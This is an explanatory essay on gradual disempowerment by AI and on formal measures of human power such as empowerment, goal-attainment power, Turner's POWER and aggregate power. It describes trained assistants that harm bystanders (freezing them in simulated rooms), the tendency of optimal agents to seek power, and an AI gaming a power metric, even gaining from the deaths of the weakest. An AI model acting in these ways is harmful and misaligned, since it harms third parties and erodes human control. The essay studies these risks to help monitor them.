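# Human empowerment metrics as a safeguard against gradual disempowerment

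## What is gradual disempowerment, and why try to measure human control?

Gradual disempowerment is a possible slow, perhaps irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over work and decisions that people used to do. Human influence means the extent to which what people do or want changes what happens. Firms, ministries and households could hand over one task after another, mostly for sensible reasons, and end up with little say over the direction of society. This could happen without deliberate misuse of AI, such as an attack with a new bioweapon, or a sudden takeover by systems that pursue their own goals, which are the focus of most writing on catastrophic AI risk.

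The term "gradual disempowerment" comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, which also called for ways to detect and quantify the loss of human control. Candidate measures now come from information theory, collective choice theory and social statistics, but it is much less clear whether any of them could protect people.

### The argument

Kulveit and colleagues use a cup of coffee to show how an economy can serve people without anyone designing it to. Almost anyone in a rich city can buy one. Farmers, hauliers and baristas supply it, mostly for their wages, and customers can pay because they are paid to work. People take part both as consumers, whose spending makes up around 70% of US output, and as workers, who have received about 60% of output in pay for over a century.

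On this account, institutions serve people partly because people control them explicitly, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and clerks cannot treat them too badly, because the police and the army come from the same population and their members can refuse an order. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." The paper gives this need at least as much weight as voting, and says its effect is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

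Culture depends on people in a similar way. Ideas and customs spread through human minds, so a custom that ruins the people who follow it tends to die out with them. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that renounced violence and sex.

AI could weaken both kinds of hold. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into more complex work. AI may come to replace people in nearly all thinking work. If it does, strikes lose their force and wages largely disappear, along with most consumer spending. A state could fund itself by taxing AI profits and police its territory with machines. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to today's oil states, which depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less accountable to them. The comparison is only suggestive, because oil states still need human police and nobody has observed a state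 that needs neither taxpayers nor police. Once AI systems both produce and consume culture, a harmful ideology could also persist without human followers.

People would go along with this mostly because of competition. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* describes an imaginary hammer factory whose owner likes the staff and has known their families for years. A rival buys robots that make hammers faster and cheaper. Customers want cheap hammers, so the owner must either replace the staff or close. Armies and governments face the same pressure from their rivals, and a country that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that does not, because people make decisions more slowly.

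The last part of the argument is that losses in one area cause losses in the others. Kulveit and colleagues argue that although the state may restrain the market, and culture may restrain the state, these connections can do harm as easily as good. Tobacco companies, for instance, used their money for decades to shape both policy and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one area can also move it to another. If a government taxed AI firms and paid every citizen an income, everyone could afford food, but citizens who used to fund the state would now depend on it, giving the state leverage over them. Kulveit and colleagues think that enough steps of this kind could leave people permanently unable to command resources or influence outcomes.

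Duvenaud says the biggest reason for hope is that people with capable and loyal AI advisers would see gradual disempowerment coming and defend themselves, but that it is not at all clear which forces will win.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep what they have, or gain, while their share of influence shrinks. For example, many Indigenous cultures in North America are in some ways more expressive than ever. Artists have better tools, digital media spread traditional knowledge further, and ties between tribes have grown stronger, but these cultures are still marginal within the states that surround them. Human culture as a whole could become marginal in the same way beside a much larger machine culture.

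In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich. AI-run businesses might outbid households for land, energy and raw materials, making food and housing unaffordable while total output grows. Entertainment could still be nearly free.

Ordinary statistics would show absolute disempowerment, since governments already track hunger and housing prices, but by then it might be late to respond. Relative disempowerment is harder to detect because most familiar statistics could be improving while it happens.

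### What income and satisfaction figures could miss

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and 60 of them go to households. A generation later it produces 1,000, and households get 120, twice as much as before. A survey of life satisfaction would probably look fine, but the household share has fallen from 60% to 12%, and most production now serves some other purpose. People could lose even more than the fall in their share suggests, because they might receive the 120 as a dividend or a state payment and have no part in deciding anything.

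*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways civilisation could fail, treats disempowerment as an endpoint in its own right, separate from extinction and collapse. People could remain numerous and prosperous, and keep their formal authority, while permanently losing any real influence. The analysis distinguishes having little influence at some moment from permanently losing any realistic means of restoring it, and identifies the permanent loss as the existential danger. A measure of present influence alone would therefore not show whether people could regain the influence they had lost.

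Another reason to measure human control is that people may lose it without noticing. RAND policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux suggested in a June 2026 interview, *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, that losing control could feel like "a convenience, a relief." Each decision to delegate might make sense on its own, but thousands or millions of them could add up to a situation in which no human decides anything. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) recommends that organisations and governments track human participation in decisions over time, since no single change will look catastrophic.

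Politics may make the slow loss even harder to see. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a scenario, set around 2049, in which governments rush relief to whichever sector is visibly collapsing while people's part in the economy shrinks year by year without a crisis to draw attention to it. The scenario offers no evidence that governments will behave this way, but the pattern is familiar. A regularly published measure of human control would at least give governments a regular reminder of the slower decline.

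Influence is hard to measure because there is no outside reference point, as Kulveit and colleagues admit for many of the systems they discuss. They also assume that today's institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2026 essay by a self-described newcomer to the field, questions how anyone established that. This is a fair question, and Duvenaud thinks human control over states is already very weak in many ways. A measure can avoid part of the problem by tracking change from today's level of influence, but it then cannot show whether that level was any good.

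### Monitor, threshold and objective

Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators for the economy, culture and politics, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems. How good these indicators need to be depends on how people use them.

The fraction could serve as a monitor. A statistics office would compute and publish it every year, and the result would not automatically trigger any action. A monitor can be fairly crude, because the office can correct a flaw in the method the next year, and the number is informative even if it only shows the direction of change. Kulveit and colleagues mainly have this use in mind.

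The same number could serve as a threshold. A law or an agreement would set a level in advance and specify the response. For example, if AI systems made more than a certain fraction of major decisions in banking, the regulator would have to require human approval for large loans. The exact level then matters, because a false alarm gives up useful automation and a missed alarm leaves people unprotected while they believe they are safe. Someone also needs the power to carry out the response. Kulveit and colleagues list where such tipping points lie among the open research questions.

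A measure could also serve as an objective, which an institution gets rewarded for raising or which developers train an AI system to increase. This is the most demanding use, because the institution or AI system can then gain by exploiting any gap between the number and actual human influence. For example, a bank that earns a bonus for human decision-making can pay employees to click "approve" on whatever the software recommends, which raises the number without increasing human influence. Kulveit and colleagues quote an older warning by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that machine learning makes people better at getting "what we can measure", and that this could itself bring on a slow catastrophe. A measure that works well as a monitor may fail badly as an objective, so evidence that it works for one use does not show that it works for the other.

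### Is the mechanism specified well enough?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) of the Czech Academy of Sciences doubts that gradual disempowerment will unfold as Kulveit and colleagues describe. Jedlička wants such scenarios to specify social mechanisms, the recurring ways in which people and institutions adopt, adapt or reject a technology. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that would make disempowerment worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, and that they reduce people to onlookers by saying little about collective action or conflict. Jedlička also argues that they assume AI spreads in roughly the same way everywhere, although the United States, China and the European Union already govern it differently.

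History partly supports the objection. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers bargained for limits on AI in 2023. AI will often displace skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than weavers did. Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could redirect its development before the technology arrives, and calls this a "social singularity".

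The original paper answers some of this. It argues that automated surveillance could predict and stop unrest, and that machine soldiers would never refuse to fire, though Jedlička considers its discussion of revolt peripheral. This reply works only if states automate their police and armies before people get angry enough to act, and the paper does not show that they will. But the historical cases do not clearly favour Jedlička either, who concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. People are likely to resist, but they may not succeed.

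The paper responds better to the objection about checks and balances, because it explains how repairs can shift the burden. It only partly answers the objection about differences between countries. If some states hold back and others do not, the most powerful economies may end up in the states where people have the least influence. This argument relies on competition between states, but the paper does not estimate how strong that competition would be.

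So the disagreement is narrower than it first looks. Jedlička accepts that some paths may end in something like the disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues describe, and that events could follow their account for a long time before unrest interrupts them. The follow-up post *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* acknowledges that the idea matters most in worlds where no rapid loss of control comes first, and adds that gradual loss makes coups more likely. Duvenaud's best guess is a slow weakening followed by something fast.

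The critique is right about the missing detail, since the 2025 paper names many feedback loops but gives no speed or strength for any of them. Later work has begun to fill in parts. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, describes a mechanism specific enough to check. It proposes that workers will face competition from teams of people and AI before they face fully autonomous systems. If those teams win out because they are more efficient, but their output drifts away from what people working alone would have valued, then important work drifts too, even though humans are still nominally doing it.

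Jedlička also points out that beliefs about a situation can change it. For example, when customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Economists have described indices that similarly help create the reality they are supposed to record. Publishing evidence of a decline in human influence might therefore rouse people to resist, or it might persuade them that disempowerment is inevitable.

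### The public debate in 2026

During 2026 the idea spread well beyond specialists. CBS News interviewed Kulveit for its October feature. In the autumn an OpenAI employee, speaking in a personal capacity, gave a lecture at Harvard that was published as *The Silent Consensus*. *The Silent Consensus* argues against the unspoken assumption that people will inevitably give up their primacy in world affairs, and describes the same sequence of delegations, each sensible on its own. In November Meta's chief AI officer wrote that nobody should be okay with a "handover" of society to AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

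Measurement has also come up in this debate, usually as a modest first step. CBS News suggested tracking how much work people cede to AI, in enough detail to show, for example, thousands of call-centre workers losing their jobs. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told the broadcaster that measuring is not enough without action. She wants developers and employers to build in "strategic friction", fixed points in a process where the work stops until a person has dealt with it.

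## How can one person's power over outcomes be given a number?

An office that monitors human influence needs a quantity it can compute. The most precise measures describe one person making a choice in a small world whose rules the analyst knows. They come from robotics and information theory (the mathematics of communication), and the oldest dates from 2005, long before the debate about gradual disempowerment.

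The measures share four terms. A *state* describes everything relevant about the situation at one moment, and an *action* is something the person can do in that state. A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state. The *horizon* is the number of steps ahead the calculation covers. Suppose a town lets one resident choose its next project from a library, a playground, a clinic and a footbridge. The state is the town as it stands, and the four choices are the actions. With a horizon of one step, the calculation stops after the town builds one project.

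The strength of the link between actions and outcomes is their *mutual information*: how much, on average, seeing one reveals about the other. If the resident picks each project equally often, an outsider needs two yes-or-no questions to find out the pick, so the outsider's uncertainty is two bits. If the town always builds what the resident picked, one look at the new building removes all of that uncertainty, and the mutual information is two bits. If the council builds whatever it likes, the building reveals nothing about the pick and the mutual information is zero. In general,

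MI(A; S′) = Σ p(a) p(s′|a) log₂ [ p(s′|a) / p(s′) ]

where p(a) is how often the person takes action a, p(s′|a) is the chance that a leads to the next state s′, and p(s′) is how often s′ comes about overall.

### Empowerment

In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, treated the link between an agent's actions and its later perceptions as a communication channel, like a telephone line. They defined empowerment as the capacity of that channel, which is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could achieve:

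Empowerment = max over p(a) of MI(A; S′)

For a horizon of n steps, A becomes the sequence of n actions, and S′ is what the person perceives after the last one. The maximum is taken over every possible mixture of actions, so the result depends on what the world allows, not on the person's habits.

Empowerment was meant to give a robot or a simulated animal something to pursue when it has no particular task. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) introduce the idea in *Empowerment* by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared.

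*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a second 2005 paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, computed the measure for an agent that can stay put or move one square in any of four directions on an endless grid. After one step the agent can be on any of 5 squares, which gives log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. After five steps it can be on any of 61, which gives 5.9 bits. A fixed box nearby blocks some routes and lowers the five-step figure slightly. A box that the agent can push raises the figure to as much as 7.8 bits, because the agent also controls where the box ends up.

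The pushable box adds nothing to the agent's empowerment if the agent cannot perceive it, because the channel in the original measure ends at the agent's own sensors. Later work on helping people mostly measures the effect on the state of the world instead, and the two measures can give different values for the same person's influence. For example, a shopper's purchases may change a factory's plans in another country without the shopper ever perceiving the change. That influence raises only the world-state measure.

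### What people could do and what they actually do

A board of directors with the right to overrule its software has the same empowerment whether or not it ever uses that right. *Effective empowerment* leaves out the maximum and is the mutual information between actions and outcomes under people's actual pattern of actions. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses this version. An analyst could in principle estimate it from records of what people did and what followed, whereas the maximum depends on the effects of actions that nobody may ever have taken.

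But effective empowerment has a serious weakness, which is that it falls when a person's choices are predictable. Suppose the resident has wanted a clinic for years and is certain to choose it. The outsider can predict that choice, so they learn nothing about it from seeing the new clinic. Effective empowerment is therefore zero, even though the town would have built any of the four. If the resident picks the clinic 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly among the other three, the score is 0.63 bits. A resident who chooses by rolling a four-sided die gets the full 2 bits.

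Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, describe the same effect with a footballer in front of an open goal, who could send the ball almost anywhere but will obviously shoot. Yang and colleagues illustrate effective empowerment with two people locked in separate rooms, and say that the one with a key scores higher even if that person chooses to stay inside. That example fits the maximum better than effective empowerment, because under their formula a key adds nothing if its owner is certain never to use it.

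One repair is to treat the person's goal as unknown. If the resident is equally likely to want any of the four projects, and always picks the one they want, the outcome again carries two bits of information about the action. Effective empowerment therefore makes more sense as a measure across many people or occasions, where goals differ, than for one person with a fixed goal. Even then, a score of zero is ambiguous, because a board that always accepts the software's recommendations may have read and agreed with all of them or read none.

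### Power as the ability to reach goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a measure based on goals, which the formula for empowerment does not include. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derived a slightly revised version from axioms, conditions they think any such measure should meet. They drew on the "capability approach" of the economist Amartya Sen, who judges how people fare by what they are able to do and be.

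A goal here is a set of states in which the person would have what they want. For each goal on a list, the analyst supposes that the person is pursuing it and works out the chance of success. Nobody has to know what the person really wants. The result is the goal-attainment capability C:

- C(s, g) = 1 if the state s already satisfies the goal g
- C(s, g) = 0 if everything has ended without g coming about
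- otherwise C(s, g) = γ × the average of C(s′, g) over the possible next states s′

The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later success count for less. With γ = 0.9, a goal that the person is sure to reach in three steps has C = 0.9³, or about 0.73. The person's goal-attainment power is then

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

where the sum covers all the goals on the list. Someone who can reach any one of k goals for certain and without delay has log₂ k bits, the same as their empowerment if each goal is a single outcome.

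Most of the axioms for I are easy to accept. The names of the goals should not matter, and adding a goal that the person has no chance of reaching should change nothing. The power given by two unrelated choices should add up, which leads to the logarithm. Discounting all goals equally should not change which of two situations gives more power, which leads to the exponent ζ (zeta).

Reliability is the most debatable axiom. Heitzig and Potham want a choice between two certain outcomes to give more power than a choice between two coin tosses. With ζ = 1, the two choices would tie, because two goals at 100% and four goals at 50% have the same sum. With ζ = 2, the certain outcomes give 1 bit and the coin tosses give 0. The axiom therefore requires ζ above 1.

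The power score can also rise when a person loses political influence. Suppose someone has a 60% chance of getting their shopping delivered on time if they want that, and a 60% chance of changing a local bylaw if they want that. If the chances become 90% and 30%, their total is unchanged and the person's political influence has halved, but with ζ = 2 the score rises from −0.47 to −0.15 bits. This is a real drawback for monitoring gradual disempowerment, in which everyday conveniences could become more reliable while larger goals slip out of reach. An analyst could report political and everyday goals separately.

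The axioms do not fix ζ any further. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, partly for symmetry. With k possible outcomes, complete control gives log₂ k bits, and pure chance gives (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which is −log₂ k when ζ = 2. This symmetry is neat but not a compelling reason to choose 2. The negative scores arise because these small examples list only future outcomes as goals. The full framework requires the present state to satisfy at least one listed goal, which keeps I at zero or above.

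### Allowing for poor choices

Empowerment takes no account of whether people can use their options well. C does, because the analyst computes it from a model of how the person behaves when pursuing each goal. In their 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham assume a mixture of habit and imperfect reasoning. A parameter β sets how strongly better options attract the person: at β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at very high β almost perfectly. If one of k options fulfils the goal, the person finds it with probability

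e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

At β = 3 and ζ = 2, power peaks at 2.4 bits, on a menu of about 19 options. On a menu of 200, the person finds the right option only 9% of the time, and power drops to 0.75 bits. Empowerment rises from 4.2 bits on the smaller menu to 7.6 bits on the larger one.

This helps considerably in detecting gradual disempowerment. If people stop practising a skill because software does the job, their formal options may stay the same while their chance of succeeding without help falls. C then falls too, provided the analyst updates the model. But if the analyst underestimates people's judgement, C will rise when their options are taken away, and officials who wanted to restrict choice could use that result to defend doing so.

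### Turner's POWER

Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced another measure, called POWER, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), which studies why AI agents with very different objectives might all tend to seek power. They consider many possible reward functions, each of which assigns a value to every state. POWER is the average of how well a perfect planner could do under each one from the present state, leaving out the reward for the present state. Suppose the value of each town project is a random number between 0 and 1. The best of four such numbers averages 0.8, so the resident's POWER is 0.8. With only one possible project it would be 0.5, so POWER does not fall to zero when a person has no choice. It also assumes that the person always makes the best possible choice.

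### Four projects under four arrangements

The town example shows how the measures behave as the resident loses control. The horizon is one step, there is no discounting, each project is one possible goal, and the resident always picks the project they want.

At first the town always builds the resident's pick. Each of the four actions leads to a different outcome, so empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Each C is 1, so I = log₂ (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2 bits as well.

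Now software replaces half of the picks with a random project, which matches the resident's pick one time in four. The resident's pick therefore goes through with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, and each of the other projects has probability 0.125. Someone who knows the pick is still uncertain about the outcome by 1.55 bits, so empowerment is 2 − 1.55, or about 0.45 bits. With ζ = 2, goal-attainment power is log₂ (4 × 0.625²), or about 0.64 bits.

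| Arrangement | Empowerment (bits) | Goal-attainment power, ζ = 2 (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| The town builds the resident's pick | 2 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Software replaces half of the picks at random | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Software always builds the clinic | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Software always builds a random project | 0 | −2 | 0.50 |

The fall in the second row is steep for someone who still gets the outcome they want five times in eight. On all three measures, the resident would be better off with two guaranteed projects than with four unreliable ones. For goal-attainment power, this ranking depends on ζ. With ζ = 1 the second row would be 1.32 bits, higher than for two guaranteed projects, and with ζ = 3 it would be slightly below zero. Anyone who based a legal threshold on this measure would have to defend the choice of ζ as well as the threshold.

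Suppose the clinic in the third row is excellent and saves lives every year. The resident may be delighted with it, but their empowerment and goal-attainment power are both zero because nothing they do makes any difference. Power and welfare are separate quantities, so a measure of power could detect relative disempowerment, but a score alone doesn't show whether people are suffering or doing well.

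### Control over things that do not matter

Empowerment and goal-attainment power agree fairly well in the town because the resident might want any of the outcomes. They can disagree completely when people control many things they do not care about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example with four goals, seven switches and three steps. One interface lets the person flip one switch per step, or none, but blocks every goal. The person has 8 choices at each step and so 8³ = 512 possible histories, which gives 9 bits of empowerment. The other interface freezes the switches and lets the person reach any of the four goals for certain, but gives only 3.7 bits of empowerment.

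Adding switches or steps can widen the gap without limit. In a social equivalent, people could adjust every detail of their apps and feeds but not change the rules that govern them.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also prove that, if the goals exclude one another, high goal-attainment power guarantees a certain minimum of empowerment, but high empowerment doesn't guarantee any power to attain goals. Even in 1,000 simulated random environments where every outcome was a possible goal, as in the town, the rank correlation between empowerment and that minimum averaged only 0.58. This favours the goal-based measure for protecting people, though it needs more information.

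### What the analyst has to supply

All of these calculations require a world model that gives the probability of each outcome after each action, including actions that nobody takes. Researchers can specify one for a grid or a maze, but nobody has one for a society. The analyst must also choose a horizon, which is the number of steps ahead to consider. On Klyubin and colleagues' grid, changing the horizon alone moves the score from 2.3 bits to 5.9.

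Goal-attainment power needs a list of goals too, and the list can distort the result. If the analyst splits "a library" into four goals by the colour of its front door, and the resident can choose the colour, the number of attainable goals rises from four to seven and power rises from 2 bits to 2.8. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge the problem and suggest treating every possible state as a goal, which removes the need for a separate list, but somebody still has to decide how finely to describe the states.

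Empowerment has the same difficulty. Wilson and colleagues studied an agent in a T-shaped maze with cheese at the end of one arm and an electric shock at the end of the other. The agent can enter either arm, where it must stay, or it can first visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. In a standard software version of the maze, the agent also observes its own position, so every action has a visibly different result and empowerment is already at its maximum before the agent knows where the cheese is. The measure showed a benefit from learning only after Wilson and colleagues simplified the observations.

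### The remote control with no labels

A short online post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, raises a more basic objection. Suppose an AI system hands someone a remote control for the universe without explaining what the buttons do. Each button has an enormous and distinct effect, so the person's empowerment is enormous, but they are hardly powerful in any useful sense. A reply to the post points out that a programming language for sound waves can produce any sound, but a piano is far more useful to most people who want to make music.

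If the resident's four buttons have no labels, empowerment is still 2 bits, because the formula depends only on what the buttons do. POWER is still 0.8, because it assumes a perfect planner who knows what each button does. Effective empowerment doesn't reflect the missing labels either, since a resident who presses buttons at random scores the full 2 bits.

Wilson and colleagues' *subjective empowerment* avoids the objection by using the person's beliefs about what each action does instead of the true probabilities. If the person thinks all four buttons are equally likely to do anything, the score is zero. In the simplified maze, an agent that has not seen the cue cannot tell the two arms apart, so it has 1 bit. After seeing the cue, it can tell all three actions apart and has about 1.6 bits. But subjective empowerment fails if the beliefs are wrong. A resident who believes the labels on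 four buttons that are connected to nothing would score 2 bits.

Goal-attainment power also avoids this problem, as long as the model of the person includes what the person does not know. Without labels, the resident presses a button at random whatever the goal, so each C is 0.25 and I is −2 bits. If every label names the wrong project, a resident who trusts the labels never gets the chosen project, so every C falls to zero. Empowerment is still 2 bits, because swapping the labels does not change how many outcomes the buttons can produce.

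If the analyst assumes that people understand their controls, goal-attainment power goes back to 2 bits and the objection applies again. To avoid this, someone has to test what people understand, for instance by asking them to produce particular outcomes and counting how often they succeed.

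## How can the power of many people be added up?

Individual scores are hard to add up because one person's power often depends on another's. Suppose the town choosing between four projects has one building site and two residents, each equally likely to want any of the four. If the town always builds the first resident's pick, that resident has 2 bits of goal-attainment power (with ζ = 2). The second resident gets their pick only when the two agree, and has −2 bits. If the town tosses a coin to decide whose pick to build, each has 0.64 bits, the same as a single resident when software replaces half of the picks at random. Both residents could have 2 bits only if the town found a second site.

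People can gain some kinds of power, such as the ability to read, without taking any from others. But land, public money and parliamentary time are limited, so an AI system that helps one person get more of them will often leave less for someone else.

### Bystander disempowerment

*Bystander disempowerment* occurs when an AI assistant reduces the power of someone other than its user. Yang and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to coordinate their work. This can happen without any intent or awareness on the assistant's part.

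To measure the loss, they compare the assistant with a reference assistant in the same surroundings, with the same user and the same bystander. For each assistant they add up the bystander's effective empowerment over time, giving later moments slightly less weight. If J is the expected total, then

D = J(with the reference assistant) − J(with the assistant under study)

and the assistant disempowers the bystander if D is above zero.

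The choice of reference matters a great deal. The experiments use an assistant that acts at random, which is convenient in a simulation but has no obvious counterpart in an office. For the meeting rooms, the natural reference would be a manager who books by hand. If that manager already took all the good rooms, the software would look harmless by comparison.

Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about actions that raise the user's present and future empowerment and lower the bystander's. Suppose the assistant takes ten more of these actions than the reference would, and each lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits, for a total of at least 2 bits. If everything else the assistant does differently restores at most 1.5 bits, the bystander must end up worse off. The theorem is close to simple arithmetic, and it doesn't show how often real assistants take such actions. But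 it does trace the loss to the assistant's choices, since two assistants in the same room may treat the same opportunities very differently.

### How often assistants harm bystanders in simulated rooms

The experiments use Disempower-Grid, a collection of simulated rooms of 5 by 5 squares. Each room contains a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls and boxes. The user and the bystander head for their own goal squares, and when either arrives, a new goal appears elsewhere. The assistant can move the boxes that block their way.

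Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of ability. They trained assistants by trial and error either to raise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. Neither objective includes the bystander. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost power.

| What the assistant can do | Objective: the user's empowerment | Objective: the user's inferred goal |
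|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The rates of 27% to 96% count any fall in power, however small. An assistant with no consistent effect on bystanders could, by chance, leave them with slightly less power than the reference does in about half of the layouts. The rates near 50% are therefore weak evidence on their own.

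The gap between the two objectives is much more convincing. It is small enough to be chance when the assistant has to work on adjacent boxes, but very large when the assistant can freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-helping assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise and freezes the bystander to remove it. The empowerment assistant assumes that the bystander moves at random when it calculates the user's empowerment, so it already allows for those movements and gains little by stopping them. The choice of reference may also help to explain the 27%. An assistant that acts at random will sometimes freeze the bystander, so any assistant that rarely does so compares well with it.

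A more capable assistant sometimes did less harm. With the empowerment objective, the rate of harm fell from 56% to 31% when the assistant could move any box instead of only adjacent ones, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user without getting in anyone's way.

The harm took different forms in the worst layouts. An assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal. Another used boxes to build a narrow gap and stood in it. In a third room, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box in place because the user never had a goal there. This last case counts as disempowerment only because a random assistant would probably have moved the box eventually. It may also be the most realistic of the three, since people can easily lose out when helping them doesn't further any software's objective.

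One obvious fix is to train the assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 further layouts, where people had to fetch a key before entering their goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Training on the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals, while the bystander reached more. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much each person's power should count. Under a plain sum, 5 bits for one person and 1 bit for another are as good as 3 bits each, which is questionable.

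### A total that favours the weakest

Heitzig and Potham propose a different total for *aggregate human power*, one number that combines the individual power of many people:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum includes a penalty of 2^(−ξI) for each person, where I is that person's goal-attainment power. The penalty is large for someone with little power and close to zero for someone with a lot. The parameter ξ (xi) is above zero and sets how strongly inequality counts.

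This formula follows from axioms in three steps. First, P should depend only on the individual scores, regardless of who has which, and should rise when anyone's score rises. Second, if someone has the same power in two situations, that person should not affect which situation ranks higher. Third, adding an all-powerful person should not change P, because the measure is about disempowerment. Together these conditions require a sum with one term per person, and each term must shrink to zero as that person's power grows.

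Two conditions then fix the shape of each term. If everyone's chances of success shrink by the same factor, the ranking of two situations should stay the same. Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one, without reversing their order, should raise P. Only the exponential penalty satisfies both conditions. The logarithm in front comes from the same additivity axiom used for the individual measure. For P, that axiom can hold only for one person at a time, so P for a whole society is not the sum of P for its parts.

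The table below gives the totals for ξ = 1. The last column averages the penalties across people before taking the logarithm.

| Each person's power (bits) | Sum of penalties | P | Averaged version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 0.25 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 and 1 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 1.91 |
| 3, 3 and 3 | 0.375 | 1.42 | 3 |
| 3, 3 and unlimited | 0.25 | 2 | 3.58 |

The first two rows have the same total of 6 bits, but the unequal pair scores less than half as much on P. Giving the stronger person 50 bits instead of 5 would raise P only from 0.91 to 1. Giving the weaker person one more bit instead would raise it to 1.83.

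Heitzig and Potham particularly want to protect a person's last bit, which is the choice between two certain outcomes. If two people have 1 bit each and ξ = 1, no gain for one can make up for the other losing that bit. They connect this to minimal individual rights. With three people, however, the protection can fail. When each has 1 bit, P is −0.58. If one person loses that bit and the others get 10 bits each, P rises to almost zero. Protecting one person against gains for a million others at the same level would take a ξ of about 20, which would make the measure extremely sensitive to whoever has the least power. Rights that should not be traded would be safer as a separate rule.

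### Tracking a growing population

Adding a third person with 3 bits lowers P from 2 to 1.42, although nobody has lost anything. This follows from the axiom that adding a person with unlimited power leaves P unchanged, which means that adding anyone with less power must lower it. When N people have I bits each and ξ = 1, P = I − log₂ N, so every doubling of the population lowers P by one bit. A country whose population doubled would appear to lose human power unless everyone could also reach twice as many goals.

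A shrinking population has the opposite effect, which is worse. If the person with 1 bit dies and drops off the list, P rises from 0.91 to 5. An AI system pursuing P with such a list could gain from the deaths of the least powerful people. The model avoids this by keeping the set of people fixed, so someone who loses everything stays in the sum with the largest penalty. Heitzig and Potham still expect difficulties in large settings over population ethics and who counts as human. A statistics office tracking a society for a century could not use a fixed list, because nearly everyone on it would be dead by the end.

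Averaging fixes part of this problem. A group of two and a group of three both score 3 if everyone has 3 bits, and for a population of constant size the average ranks situations exactly as P does. But it violates the axiom about all-powerful people. A newcomer with unlimited power raises the average from 3 to 3.58 without making anyone else better off, so the arrival of a few very powerful people could hide a small decline among everyone else. The average also rises when the weakest people die or drop out of the data, as before. It is probably the better version for monitoring, provided the office also publishes the population size and the number of people near the bottom.

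A more serious problem for detecting gradual disempowerment is that both versions depend mostly on the weakest people. Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 100 have no power and 900 have 10 bits each, enough to reach any of 1,024 goals. The averaged score is 3.31. If the 900 all fall to 5 bits, or 32 goals, they lose almost all of their options, but the score falls only to 2.96. With ξ = 0.2 it would fall by nearly half, from 1.62 to 0.86, but such a low ξ gives up the protection of the last bit. Every society includes infants and seriously ill people who have very little power on any such measure. An office that wanted to notice a broad, slow loss would do better to publish the median and the rest of the distribution as well.

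### Power over time

P describes only one moment, so Heitzig and Potham also define a long-term measure L, which combines P over the whole future:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηP))^ρ]

The sum covers every moment t from now on, P is the aggregate power at that moment, and E is the average over possible futures. As in the individual measure, γ is a discount factor. The parameters η and ρ are both positive. Raising η gives more weight to moments when people have little power, and raising ρ gives more weight to bad futures.

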